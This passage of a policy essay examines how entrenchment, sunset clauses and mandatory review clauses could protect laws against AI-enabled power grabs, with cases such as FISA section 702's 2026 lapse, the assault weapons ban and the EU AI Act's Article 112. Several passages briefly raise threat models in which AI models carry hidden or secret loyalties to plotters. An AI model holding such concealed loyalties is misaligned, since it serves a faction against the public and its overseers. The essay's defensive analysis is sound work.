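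Compliance costs can discourage repeal. A company that has already paid for access controls and tamper-proof logs saves little if the law is repealed, and may prefer that its competitors keep paying too. This would probably deter ordinary lobbying for repeal, but not someone plotting to seize power, who wants the logs gone for reasons other than cost and can switch them off at almost no expense. Requirements built into hardware would be harder to reverse. If every armed robot were built to need authorisation from two separate commands, a government would have to refit the robots one by one to remove the requirement.

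Lawmakers can also hand decisions to a body that politicians find hard to control, as many have done by letting central banks set interest rates. According to one account of the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which regulates how federal agencies make decisions, Democrats supported it because they expected to lose the presidency and slower procedures would make it harder for a Republican president's appointees to reverse New Deal policies. Levinson and Sachs point out that this kind of protection depends on the new arrangement being harder to undo than it was to create. An AI inspectorate could be quite effective against a power grab by a company's chief executive, who cannot dismiss the inspectors. A president may be able to dismiss them. In 2025 the Supreme Court let Donald Trump keep members of several independent agencies out of office while they challenged their dismissals.

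If the executive stops enforcing the law, a right to sue would let private parties take the case to court. But the right disappears if the legislature repeals the statute that created it. Federal courts also generally refuse to hear people whose only injury is one they share with everyone else, and most victims of a power grab are in that position in its early stages. The statute would work better if it gave the right to sue to people with a personal injury, such as an engineer fired for reporting a hidden loyalty in a model.

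Government contracts are harder to escape than statutes because courts make the government pay damages when it breaks them, though courts usually do not order it to perform. A supply contract might require a military model to refuse illegal orders, but the two parties could agree to drop that term. In some of the scenarios that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe, those parties are the plotters. Long contracts could make matters worse if they committed the armed forces to a single supplier for ten years.

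Treaties also let other governments watch whether a commitment is kept. According to research by Andrew Moravcsik that Levinson and Sachs cite, the governments most in favour of binding human rights treaties in the late 1940s were new democracies that feared a return of dictatorship at home. An AI treaty with foreign inspectors would be valuable for the same reason, since a president can't dismiss another country's inspectors. He can still expel them and withdraw from the treaty, as Trump twice withdrew from the Paris climate agreement, and in American courts a later statute overrides an earlier treaty. The main protection is that other governments would notice such a move. The treaty would be hard to get, because those governments would also have to accept inspectors in their own military programmes.

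The strongest kind of practical entrenchment is broad public attachment. Levinson and Sachs cite the constitutional scholar Bruce Ackerman's view that an all-out attack on the Civil Rights Act or the Voting Rights Act would take a political effort as large as the one that produced them. But public attachment protects a law better against legislators than against courts. In 2013 the Supreme Court disabled the part of the Voting Rights Act that made some states get federal approval before changing their election rules, because the formula for selecting those states relied on data about forty years old. Congress had renewed the law by huge majorities in 2006 without changing the formula.

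People in power can use practical entrenchment too, and Levinson and Sachs observe that the law does little to stop them. In 2011 Wisconsin's Republicans sharply restricted the bargaining rights of public-sector unions, which mostly supported Democrats, and exempted the unions that had endorsed the governor. A president could go further by running the police, the tax office and the benefits system on AI from one loyal supplier. A later Congress could cancel the arrangement by simple majority, but might find no one else able to run those services.

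## Sunset clauses: rules and powers that expire

A sunset clause works in the opposite direction from entrenchment, because the law or power lapses unless the legislature renews it. The voting rules stay the same, but the burden of winning votes shifts from the law's opponents to its supporters. To repeal an ordinary American statute, opponents need a House majority, usually sixty Senate votes to end debate, and either the president's signature or two thirds of both houses to override a veto. When a statute has a sunset clause, supporters need the same to renew it. Opponents can block renewal at any one of these stages, and they may not even need a vote, because House leaders can decline to schedule one before the law expires.

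The simplest sunset clause ends the law without a review. Frazier thinks, in *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, that this often suits emergency laws. Other clauses set a test period, the criteria for judging the law and the share of votes needed to renew it. Renewal may start another period or make the law permanent.

### Expiring safeguards and expiring powers

An end date on a safeguard helps someone trying to seize power. Suppose Congress requires developers to report their largest training runs, but the duty lapses after three years. A president colluding with one developer can threaten to veto the renewal or ask an ally to delay it until the date passes, so the duty can end without anyone having to argue publicly for secrecy.

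An end date on a dangerous power makes it harder for a president to keep that power. Suppose Congress lets the president take control of private computing clusters in an emergency. If the power is permanent, Congress can take it back only by passing a bill that the president can veto. If it lapses after ninety days, the president has to persuade both houses to renew it.

Some laws both restrain power and grant it. An AI inspectorate that can copy model weights would restrain a company's chief executive, but it could also give a president access that rivals lack. Drafters could make companies' duty to open their records to inspectors permanent and set an expiry date for the power to copy the weights.

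A sunset clause offers no protection once the person holding the power controls the renewal vote. Germany's Enabling Act of March 1933 let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament, and it was due to lapse in April 1937. By then the Reichstag had no opposition parties left, and it renewed the act in 1937 and 1939. Hitler extended it by decree in 1943.

### Twelve years of votes

A short calculation gives a sense of how much the default matters. The inputs are illustrative, since nobody knows the real chances.

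Suppose a safeguard needs renewal every three years and has an 80 per cent chance each time. To last twelve years it must win four votes in a row, and the chance of that is 0.8^4, or about 41 per cent. If the same safeguard had no end date and a 5 per cent chance of repeal in each three-year period, its chance of lasting twelve years would be 0.95^4, or about 81 per cent. A sunset is more useful for a dangerous power. With the same odds, the power has about a 59 per cent chance of ending within twelve years if it has a sunset, against 19 per cent if it doesn't.

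Much of the gap comes from the number of renewal votes. A safeguard that needed only one renewal in those twelve years, with the same 80 per cent chance of passing, would survive about as often as the permanent one.

Multiplying the chances is valid only if the votes are independent, which is unrealistic. The same party may hold power for a decade, or public opinion may turn against AI regulation and stay there. Suppose there is a three-in-four chance that politics stays friendly to the safeguard for all twelve years, and a one-in-four chance that it stays hostile. In friendly times, each renewal has a 95 per cent chance of passing and the chance of repeal in each period is 1 per cent. In hostile times, those chances are 35 and 17 per cent. The average chances of renewal and repeal are still 80 and 5 per cent.

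| Chance of lasting twelve years | Renewal every three years | In force until repealed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent votes | 41% | 81% |
| Friendly or hostile politics that persists | 61% | 84% |
| The hostile case alone | 1.5% | 47% |

Correlation raises the overall chance of survival and narrows the gap, but it also concentrates the failures in the hostile case, when a safeguard against a power grab would matter most. If the parties took turns in office instead, the chance of survival would be slightly below the independent figure. Two votes at 95 per cent and two at 65 per cent still average 80 per cent, but the safeguard would survive all four only 38 per cent of the time.

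The calculation covers only whether a rule survives, not how good it is. A rule left untouched for twelve years may be useless, while one renewed four times may have improved each time if legislators used the renewals to examine it.

### The assault weapons ban

In 1994 Congress passed a ten-year ban on the manufacture and sale of certain semi-automatic weapons and of magazines holding more than ten rounds. An earlier version had passed the House by 216 votes to 214, so the end date may well have helped the final bill pass.

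In March 1996, after Republicans won control of Congress, the House voted 239 to 173 to repeal the ban, but the Senate never took up the bill and the ban stayed in force. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to extend the ban for ten years, as an amendment to a bill protecting gun makers from lawsuits. The bill's supporters then turned against it, and it failed 90 to 8. President George W. Bush had said he would sign an extension, but House leaders did not schedule a vote on one, and the ban expired on 13 September 2004.

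The ban survived after the House voted against it by a 66-vote margin, but lapsed six months after a Senate majority voted to keep it. The outcomes differed because the ban stayed in force by default until its sunset date, when it expired unless Congress renewed it.

Legislators had evidence about the federal assault weapons ban to consider. Christopher Koper's 2004 evaluation for the Justice Department concluded that renewing the ban would probably have a small effect on gun violence at best, perhaps too small to measure reliably. One reason was that weapons and magazines made before the ban had stayed legal. A member of Congress could have used this to argue for ending the ban or for extending it to those older weapons and magazines. The House did not vote on the question, so its members did not have to choose.

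### Section 702 after its expiry

The best recent test of a sunset clause on a government power is section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. It lets American intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American phone and internet companies without a court order for each target. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025), a special court approves the whole programme for up to a year at a time.

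*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) cites an official estimate of 349,823 Section 702 targets in 2025. The agencies also collect messages between those targets and Americans, which the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) can search without a warrant. Such a collection would be very useful to a government that wanted to use AI to identify its critics.

Congress enacted section 702 in 2008 with an automatic repeal date and has extended it repeatedly. The House passed the main renewals by 301 votes to 118 in 2012, 256 to 164 in 2018 and 273 to 147 in 2024. That year, a proposal to require a warrant for searches of Americans' messages failed in a 212 to 212 tie. Congress instead wrote the FBI's internal approval rules into law and renewed the power for only two years.

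Those votes brought some scrutiny. FBI searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The fall began before the 2024 act, so the new rules cannot explain all of it, but an agency facing a renewal vote has good reason to show restraint.

In April 2026 the power came up for renewal again. Guariglia (2026) reported in *Keep Pushing* that, after an overnight standoff, members of both parties who wanted a warrant requirement had held the extension to ten days. Further legislation moved the expiry date to 12 June. Then President Trump chose Bill Pulte as acting director of national intelligence. Pulte is a mortgage official whom Sledge (2026) calls a loyalist in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*.

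Democrats who had long supported the programme turned against renewing it. In early June seven Republicans joined them to defeat an extension in a Senate procedural vote (CBS News, *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears*, 2026). On 11 June the House rejected a short extension by 198 votes to 218; 19 Republicans voted against it and seven Democrats voted for it (Roll Call, *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse*, 2026). Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee and a supporter of the programme, said of Pulte's possible access to Americans' data, "It's a machine gun in the hand of a 5-year-old." The next day section 702 was automatically repealed, along with the rest of its part of the act (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*, 2026).

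A sunset on a dangerous power is meant for cases much like this one. Legislators who had accepted the power withdrew their support because of who was about to control it. If section 702 had been permanent, they would have had to pass a repeal bill, which Trump could have vetoed.

But collection continued, because the court had approved the programme for another year in March and the law lets collection go on until that approval runs out. The Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group, gives the expiry date as 17 March 2027. In June Himes said that no court had tested this arrangement, and the committee's Republican chairman, Rick Crawford, wondered whether companies would keep cooperating without the statute's protection from lawsuits. Collection was still going on in December. A similar exception applied in 2020, when section 215 of the Patriot Act lapsed but Congress let the FBI keep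 using it in investigations that had already begun.

The tail removed most of the pressure to reach a decision. By mid-July lawmakers seemed in no hurry, according to Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026). In November intelligence officials asked Congress to restore the power, and members of both parties hoped to do so before Democrats take control of Congress in January. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence policy bill. More than 25 civil society groups objected that this would avoid a proper debate and vote. As of 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether to include it.

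A drafter who puts an end date on an AI power should also specify what else ends on that date. If police may train a model on citizens' messages for two years, ending that permission does little unless they must also delete the model.

### Canada's five-year override

Section 33 of Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms, the notwithstanding clause, lets Parliament or a provincial legislature declare that a law will operate despite certain rights, including freedom of expression and equality. The declaration lapses after five years, but the legislature can renew it any number of times. A legislature can normally sit for at most five years, so voters get an election before a renewal. Legislatures can't use the clause to override the right to vote or the requirement to hold elections.

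Quebec has reconsidered some of its declarations as they neared expiry and routinely renewed others. In 1982 its government attached declarations to all the province's existing laws to protest the new constitution. The government that took office in 1985 let them lapse. In December 1988 Quebec used the clause to require that outdoor commercial signs be only in French, after the Supreme Court had ruled against a similar restriction. In 1993, with that declaration about to expire, the governing party replaced the rule with one that allowed other languages as long as French predominated. Quebec has also renewed declarations in several public pension laws for decades, with very little public debate.

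The most disputed use is Bill 21, a 2019 law that bars some public employees, including teachers and police officers, from wearing religious symbols at work. Quebec attached the declaration before any court had ruled on the law. *What the Supreme Court got right, and very wrong* (Macfarlane, 2026) treats this as an implicit admission that the law violated the Charter. The government that passed the law won a larger majority in 2022, and the legislature renewed the declaration in 2024. *The Charter's Missing Safeguard* (Rovinsky, 2026) argues that elections are a poor check on an override when most voters support restricting a minority's rights.

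On 27 November 2026, the Supreme Court of Canada held in *English Montreal School Board v. Quebec (Attorney General)* that Quebec had validly used the override for Bill 21. Three of the seven judges would have struck down central provisions under the Charter's separate guarantee of sex equality, according to *Supreme Confusion, Notwithstanding* (Hartery, 2026). All seven agreed that one section, which requires people to uncover their faces, violated democratic rights when applied to members of the legislature. The override does not apply to those rights, so it could not save the section in that case.

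Four judges also held that courts may still declare a law inconsistent with the Charter while an override keeps it in force. Such a declaration would give voters and legislators an independent judgment before the next renewal. They did not have one when Quebec renewed Bill 21 while the case was still in the courts. Lawyers expect such declarations to encourage more challenges, according to *SCC's Bill 21 ruling offers new tool to challenge notwithstanding clause uses* (Mach, 2026). The Court will hear a Saskatchewan appeal on the same question in March 2027.

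An emergency AI power could borrow two features from section 33. An election would always take place before the power expired, and the power could never cover certain subjects, however often the legislature renewed it.

### Scrutiny or routine renewal

Jacob Gersen's *Temporary Legislation* (2007), the standard American study, treats an expiring law as a way to spread a decision over time. Passing a law more than once takes more work, but legislators know more at the second vote than at the first. Gersen also thinks that temporary laws can correct for panic after a disaster and that they strengthen Congress against the president, who must ask for an extension. His argument is mostly theoretical, so it is a better guide to what sunset clauses could do than to how often they do it.

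American states have tried sunset clauses on a larger scale. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and about three dozen states had one within five years. These laws closed agencies on a fixed timetable unless the legislature renewed them. Reviewing dozens of small licensing boards took a lot of time and rarely led to closures, and within about fifteen years roughly a dozen states had repealed or suspended their laws.

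Texas kept its sunset system and gave it a permanent commission with its own staff, which studies most state agencies about every twelve years. By the commission's count, the process has abolished around forty agencies and merged around fifty others. Having staff and time for the reviews probably explains much of this effect. Politicians have also used the deadline as leverage. In 2017 the legislature ended its regular session without renewing several agencies, including the board that licenses doctors, after the lieutenant governor had held back the renewal bill to force a special session on unrelated priorities. Legislators renewed the agencies in that session. An AI inspectorate with an expiry date would be equally vulnerable to this tactic.

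In Australia, most federal regulations lapse about ten years after registration unless the government remakes them. This clears away rules that nobody uses, and an official review in 2017 supported keeping the system. But because the government decides whether to remake a regulation, a minister could end a safeguard by letting it lapse, without a vote in Parliament. The Attorney-General can also postpone an expiry.

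Congress created a tax credit for business research in 1981 as a temporary measure and extended it more than a dozen times before making it permanent in 2015. Critics of temporary tax provisions, including the legal scholar Rebecca Kysar, argue that expiry dates give politicians a reason to keep asking the beneficiaries for campaign money. Companies will lobby hard to renew a tax credit, but a safeguard against AI power grabs pays nobody, so it would probably not be renewed as easily.

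### AI laws with end dates

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act took effect in May 2024 and was due to expire a year later. It created a state office for AI policy and required some businesses to tell customers when they were dealing with generative AI. In 2025 the legislature extended the act to July 2027 and narrowed the disclosure duty. Most businesses must now disclose only when a customer clearly asks, and licensed professionals only in high-risk interactions.

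The short deadline did lead legislators to return to the law and change it. It is less clear whether they learned anything from the law in practice, because it had been in force for less than a year when they voted. The stakes were also much lower than for a law against power grabs, since this one dealt with chatbots that fail to identify themselves.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, and the override would have expired after three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still have regulated how people use AI.

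The override would have covered a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on watermarks. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, with state attorneys general enforcing the federal standards. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn a floor for state laws into a ceiling.

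Under the three-year limit, those who wanted to keep states out would have needed Congress to act again. If Congress did nothing, the override would have ended and states could have enforced any laws they had not repealed. But AI changes a lot in three years, and those laws would by then have contained outdated numbers and definitions that state legislators had little reason to update. Congress might also have renewed the override. In 1998 it banned new state taxes on internet access for three years, then repeatedly extended the ban and made it permanent in 2016.

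On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the larger draft. It would require frontier developers to publish risk frameworks, undergo independent audits and report incidents. The bill keeps the draft's aim of displacing differing state rules. In their summary, the sponsors promise uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state regulation, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

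The end date matters even more in a bill of this kind. If uniform standards displace state law for three years, developers have to win another vote to keep them, whereas if the displacement is permanent, states that find the standards too weak have to get a repeal through Congress. Neither kind of displacement had happened by the autumn. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer and that none had reached the House floor by 17 September.

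### The case for sunsets in AI law

The argument for putting end dates on AI laws usually starts with how long bad statutes last. Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, point out that businesses reorganise themselves around a new law, and some then have a stake in keeping it. They give the example of a compute threshold that is set to catch only the largest models but catches many ordinary ones a few years later. Frazier also cites a rule that truck drivers who stop on the road must set out warning triangles, which makes little sense for a driverless truck. Dickinson and Frazier say a sunset clause "flips the burden of proof", because renewing a rule then requires evidence.

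Gersen gives this some support by proposing a presumption in favour of temporary laws as a response to newly recognised risks. Also, a legislator who doubts an AI law may accept it for five years but not for ever, and a temporary safeguard is better than none.

However, a sunset clause requires a law's supporters to win another vote, not to prove that the law works. Legislators don't have to look at evidence, and they can let a law expire without giving a reason, as the House did with the assault weapons ban. Evidence would also be hard to find for a safeguard against power grabs. Auditors can check that companies filed their reports, but nobody can measure how many coups the reports prevented. Requiring proof that each rule works will therefore tend to remove rules against rare disasters.

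Letting a useful reporting duty lapse can also do much more harm than keeping an obsolete one. An obsolete duty that lasts three years too long makes developers fill in pointless forms and makes a few smaller companies pay for lawyers they should not need. If a useful duty lapses while someone is preparing to seize power, there may be no fair vote in which to restore it. Dickinson and Frazier were writing about AI regulation in general, where this difference is much smaller.

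Duties that expire can also fail before their end date. Frazier warns that a vague sunset clause leaves companies unsure whether a law will last. A developer that expects a logging requirement to expire in eighteen months has little reason to invest in tamper-proof logs, and without that investment it has no stake in defending the law.

Dickinson and Frazier themselves doubt that sunsets will work as intended. Legislators would have to fund evaluators, commission studies and admit mistakes, but elections reward visible action. Dickinson and Frazier would rather leave most AI harms to the courts, which can apply old rules on negligence and defective products to new facts. That seems reasonable for a car crash or a defamatory chatbot, but it offers little protection against a power grab, because a lawsuit comes after the harm, and by then the defendant may control the police who enforce the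 judgment.

The cases support end dates for powers far more than for safeguards, as well as long intervals and a staffed body to do the review. End dates can still be useful for a safeguard's technical details, where outdated rules are the real problem. The main danger there is a gap in coverage if the details expire before they are replaced.

### Expiry only on replacement

Drafters can avoid the gap by writing that an old rule lapses only when its successor is in force. Many American state constitutions take the same approach to public offices, keeping an official in post until a successor has qualified so that a late election does not leave the office empty. The European Union adopted the General Data Protection Regulation in 2016 but kept its 1995 data protection directive in force until 25 May 2018, when the new rules began to apply.

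Biden's AI order used a version of this device by requiring developers to report under a default threshold until the Secretary of Commerce replaced it.

The statute has to define what counts as a replacement, because otherwise a hostile agency could end the original rule by issuing an empty successor. For a reporting duty, the statute might require that the new rule identify the most capable models by some published measure, cover at least the developers whose models pass that measure, and already be in force. If the new rule failed that test, people with a right to sue could ask a court to keep the old threshold in force. Congress could still repeal everything by ordinary statute, but it would have to do so openly.

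The drawback is that a bad rule can last for years. No Child Left Behind, the American schools law signed in 2002, was due for renewal after about five years, but Congress kept funding it and did not replace it until December 2015. The law required every pupil to be proficient in reading and mathematics by 2014, which schools could not achieve. From 2012 the Obama administration released more than forty states from this target, on conditions set by the Department of Education. Congress's failure to update the target gave the executive a great deal of discretion over the states.

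For a law against AI power grabs, a gap in protection would be worse than a few years of needless paperwork, since the executive may be what the law is meant to restrain. Letting the old rule expire only when its replacement takes effect avoids that gap, but it also removes the deadline for replacing the rule. Something else has to prompt the replacement, such as a fixed date by which a named body must publicly reassess the old rule while it stays in force.

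## Mandatory review clauses

Unlike a sunset clause, a mandatory review clause leaves the law in force even if nobody acts by the set date. If a president blocks the review, the safeguard stays in force with its old definitions and numbers, so a review clause is much safer for a law against AI power grabs. But officials can also miss the date without any effect on the law, and they often do.

### The parts of a review clause

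Drafters must decide who conducts the review, what evidence reviewers can use, how often reviews must take place, what can trigger an early one, and what must happen as a result.

Two Canadian statutes assign the review to different people. Section 51 of the Railway Safety Act, in the version published by Department of Justice Canada (2013), required the minister to appoint one or more reviewers within five years and to put their report before both houses of Parliament. The Parliament of Canada's *Bill C-36*, the anti-terrorism law that followed the attacks of September 2001, required a parliamentary committee to begin a review within three years and to report within a year of starting, or later if Parliament allowed. A minister can appoint experts but can also appoint friends, which matters a great deal when the law exists to restrain ministers. A committee is harder for one person to control,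 unless the governing party has a majority on it.

Committees of both houses began reviewing the anti-terrorism law in December 2004 and took more than two years. Two of the police powers in the same law had an end date, which forced a decision that the review had not. In February 2007, a month before its own committee delivered its final report, the House of Commons let both powers lapse by 159 votes to 124.

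Reviewers who have no data of their own depend on what companies and officials choose to tell them, so a good clause requires someone to collect evidence from the start. The European Commission's guidelines recommend at least three full years of data before a full evaluation, according to the European Court of Auditors' 2018 report *Ex-post review of EU legislation*. An AI rule can go out of date faster than that. Drafters could keep the long interval but allow a defined event or a request from a minority of legislators to trigger an earlier review.

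### What has to follow a review

The weakest clauses require only a report or, weaker still, a meeting. Section 49 of Canada's amending formula required one conference, which the first ministers held in 1996 without deciding anything. A public, well-researched report can still be useful, but nobody has to act on it.

A slightly stronger clause requires an official reply. Committees of Canada's House of Commons, for example, can ask the government for a full response within 120 days. The government can reject every recommendation, but it has to give reasons that journalists and opponents can criticize.

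A compulsory vote makes legislators take a position. The US House avoided taking one when it let the assault weapons ban expire. Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020 required the House of Commons to vote every six months on whether the government's temporary powers should continue. Members approved them by 330 to 24 in September 2020 and by 484 to 76 in March 2021. The US National Emergencies Act of 1976 similarly requires each house of Congress to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending any emergency a president has declared. Neither house held such a vote until 2019, although presidents had declared dozens of emergencies by then. When both houses voted to end one, President Trump vetoed the resolution and the emergency continued. A compulsory vote is therefore a poor substitute for an end date on a dangerous power.

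The strongest consequence is a draft amendment that takes effect unless the legislature rejects it. Congress used this method to close military bases, which members had fought to keep in their own districts. An independent commission drew up a list, and once the president approved it, the closures went ahead unless Congress passed a resolution against the whole list within 45 days. Congress let all four lists between 1991 and 2005 stand. The US Sentencing Commission's changes to federal sentencing guidelines also take effect unless Congress passes a law to stop them, as it did in 1995 when the commission tried to equalise penalties for crack and powder cocaine.

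This would work well for a compute threshold, because Congress could no longer keep an obsolete number by doing nothing. But whoever controls the reviewing body could also weaken a safeguard while Congress did nothing, and a president nominates the members of most such bodies. The method suits a number that can change only within limits set by the statute, but it is a bad way to change a ban.

### Eight European laws and fourteen criteria

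*The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* (Schrepel, 2025) scores eight EU digital laws adopted between 2022 and 2024 on fourteen criteria. The laws cover data sharing, online platforms, computer security, semiconductors and AI. The criteria include whether anyone must collect data on a law's effects, whether defined evidence prompts a revision, which parts of the law can change, and who can start a revision.

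Nearly all of the eight EU laws Schrepel examined set review dates, usually three to five years apart. The first review of the Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, is not due until 2030. About three quarters of the laws require some data collection, but only the Digital Services Act has anything like continuous monitoring, and only for very large platforms. Schrepel found defined indicators in only two laws, the Chips Act and the AI Act. The Chips Act's indicators include the number of small firms taking part and the venture capital they attract. The other six laws use phrases such as "where appropriate", which leave the Commission to decide whether to act on a review.

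Only the Commission can start a revision of any of the eight laws. Schrepel calls this a single point of failure and wants national authorities and civil society to be able to trigger a review once a law's effects pass a set threshold. *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act*, also by Schrepel, in The Regulatory Review, suggests basing the threshold on reported incidents or small companies' compliance costs. Another version would let governments representing at least 35 per cent of the EU's population petition for a review. These changes would let more bodies demand a review, but under the EU's treaties nearly all legislative proposals must come from the Commission. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, can ask for a proposal but cannot make the Commission write one.

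Incident counts would also be a poor trigger for a law against power grabs, because a successful plot might be the first incident. Deployments would give earlier warning, so a review could begin, for example, when an army first fields armed robots that need no human crew.

Schrepel scored eight laws on what they require, which is only a partial guide to what officials do. The AI Act ranked among the most adaptive, so its first years are a fair test of how much a well-drafted review clause achieves.

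### Article 112 of the AI Act

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and most of its rules apply in stages. It bans a few uses of AI and imposes duties on "high-risk" uses listed in an annex, such as screening job applicants. Article 112 of the Act gives the review dates.

| Subject of the review | First due | Repeated |
|---|---|---|
| The banned practices and the listed high-risk uses | August 2025 | Every year |
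| The broad areas from which high-risk uses can come, transparency duties, and supervision | August 2028 | Every four years |
| Voluntary codes of conduct | August 2028 | Every three years |
| The whole act, including whether the EU needs an AI agency | August 2029 | Every four years |
| Enforcement | August 2031 | No |

The annual reviews continue for as long as the Commission keeps its power to update technical parts of the act, initially until 2029. Under Article 112, the Commission "shall, if necessary" propose amendments. Schrepel writes that the article merely allows the Commission to propose them after a technological breakthrough, but the practical difference is small because the Commission judges what is necessary.

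Only the annual review has a track record so far. In June 2025 the Commission postponed the first one because rules on general-purpose AI models, due to apply that August, were more urgent, according to *EU AI Act’s first review of bans, high-risk uses expected in fall* (Bertuzzi, 2025). By March 2026 it was promising a report in April (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI Act’s bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April*). It adopted the report on 20 May 2026, more than nine months late.

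The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) drew on three kinds of evidence. Officials asked national governments for their views, and most saw no need for changes yet. A public consultation in the summer of 2025 brought 547 responses. The Commission's AI Office sorted 3,791 incidents from an Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development database compiled mainly from news reports. Almost half fell outside the AI Act or under other EU laws, and about 30 per cent deserved a closer look. The most recent incidents dated from May 2025, so the incident data was a year old when the report came out.

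The Commission concluded that it was too early to judge how well the bans worked and proposed no change to the high-risk list. It found one likely gap in the act, which did not ban AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse. It also marked several subjects for monitoring, including therapy chatbots and deepfakes used in political disinformation.

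The EU did close the gap, but the review played little part. Lawmakers had been pressing for a ban since users of xAI's chatbot Grok generated sexual images of real people on a large scale around the New Year. Negotiators agreed on one on 7 May, according to digitalGOV's *The European Commission has published an annual report on its review* (2026), and the Commission adopted its report thirteen days later. The ban has applied since 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Work on the review may have helped the negotiators, since the Commission had already told a member of the European Parliament that the existing bans did not cover such images. But the scandal and an ordinary bill would probably have produced the ban without a review clause.

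That bill was the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, while its first review was overdue. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the bill postponed most of the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027. The bill also weakened companies' duty to ensure their staff understand AI. The Commission proposed these major changes six months before it finished the review, and negotiators agreed on them before the report was published.

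The delay will also weaken later reviews. The first three annual reviews fall due before companies have to follow most of the high-risk rules, so the Commission will be judging a list that has had little practical effect. Evidence is scarce too. *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) traces how information should travel from companies through national authorities and advisory bodies to the Commission. It finds that the act sets no clear technical basis for moving this information on a large scale, and proposes standard testing environments to produce comparable data. Several governments have not yet appointed all their authorities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The Advisory Forum, which is supposed to pass on outside expertise, adopted its rules of procedure only on 16 November 2026, at its second meeting, according to Uuk (2026),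 in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

The Commission's choice of evidence is a bigger problem for anyone copying Article 112 into a law against power grabs. Its report left out hypothetical incidents and considered only harm that had happened or was reasonably likely to follow from an incident. It also excluded incidents involving military AI, which the act doesn't cover. Both choices make sense for a law about recruitment software and face recognition, but a reviewer who used the same method to look for AI with secret loyalties would find nothing to report until somebody had used such a system. A statute on power grabs would have to tell reviewers to examine what AI systems could do and who controls them, including in the armed forces.

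### How often reviews happen on time

The Commission's delay was typical. The European Court of Auditors checked reviews that four Commission departments carried out between 2013 and 2016, and found that 69 of 85 were late. The average delay was just over a year, and about 16 months for the most thorough kinds of review. The Commission rarely explained the delays to Parliament and the Council. Some had good causes, such as national governments applying a law late.

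The EU had one of the better systems for reviewing existing laws, ranking fifth among OECD members in 2015. Of the 34 new laws in the auditors' sample, 32 contained a review clause, but the EU's institutions had never agreed on what the term meant. One clause might call for a "review" and another for a "report on the implementation and impact", without making clear whether the Commission had to judge if the law was working.

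Most of the finished reports (79 of 88) set out what should happen next. Parliament and the Council were the intended readers, but within six months of receiving a report, Parliament had reacted to only 17 of 77 and the Council to only 27. Both may have used the reports later.

One of the auditors' examples concerns car emissions. In November 2013 the Commission warned in a review that the official laboratory tests might not reflect driving on real roads, so cars could pollute more than the limits allowed. Two months later it published its analysis for a new emissions law without taking the warning into account. In September 2015 it emerged that Volkswagen had fitted cars with software that cut emissions only during tests. No rule had obliged anyone to respond to the review.

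In Canada, some reviews have been more than a decade late. The law that protects federal employees who report wrongdoing required an independent review in 2012, five years after it took effect, but the government did not launch one until November 2022. *Establishing a Procedural Safeguard for Mandatory Statutory Reviews* (2026), a letter from campaigners to the Speaker of the House of Commons, uses this law as its main example of what it calls a frequent failure to hold required reviews. The Lobbying Act requires a parliamentary review every five years, but in 2023 John Brassard, the chair of a Commons committee, asked a witness why there had been none since 2012, according to openparliament.ca. Parliament did meet its deadline for reviewing a ten-year health plan. A committee began that review in 2008 and tabled its report that June, within the three months allowed, according to *Parliamentary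 Committees*, the House of Commons of Canada's official list of reports due.

Since 2015, British ministers who make regulations affecting business have had to include a duty to review them within five years, or explain why a review would be inappropriate. The Regulatory Policy Committee, which checks the quality of these reviews for the government, has complained that departments submit far fewer reviews than are due.

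The US Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its air quality standards every five years, and people can sue if it does not. The agency has often been late, but in the 1990s the American Lung Association won a court order that set a timetable for one overdue review. In 1997 the agency adopted the first American standards for fine particles, which are especially harmful.

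A similar right to sue would be harder to use for a safeguard against power grabs, because few citizens could show the personal injury that federal courts require. A simpler solution is to have the duty to review and the power to demand evidence pass automatically to an auditor who answers to the legislature if the responsible agency misses its deadline.

### Asking voters whether to reopen a constitution

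Fourteen American states apply a review clause to their whole constitution, which requires them to ask voters at regular intervals whether to call a convention to revise it. The question must appear on the ballot every ten years in five of these states, every sixteen in Michigan and every twenty in the other eight. The clauses are meant to stop legislators from blocking reforms that would reduce their own power.

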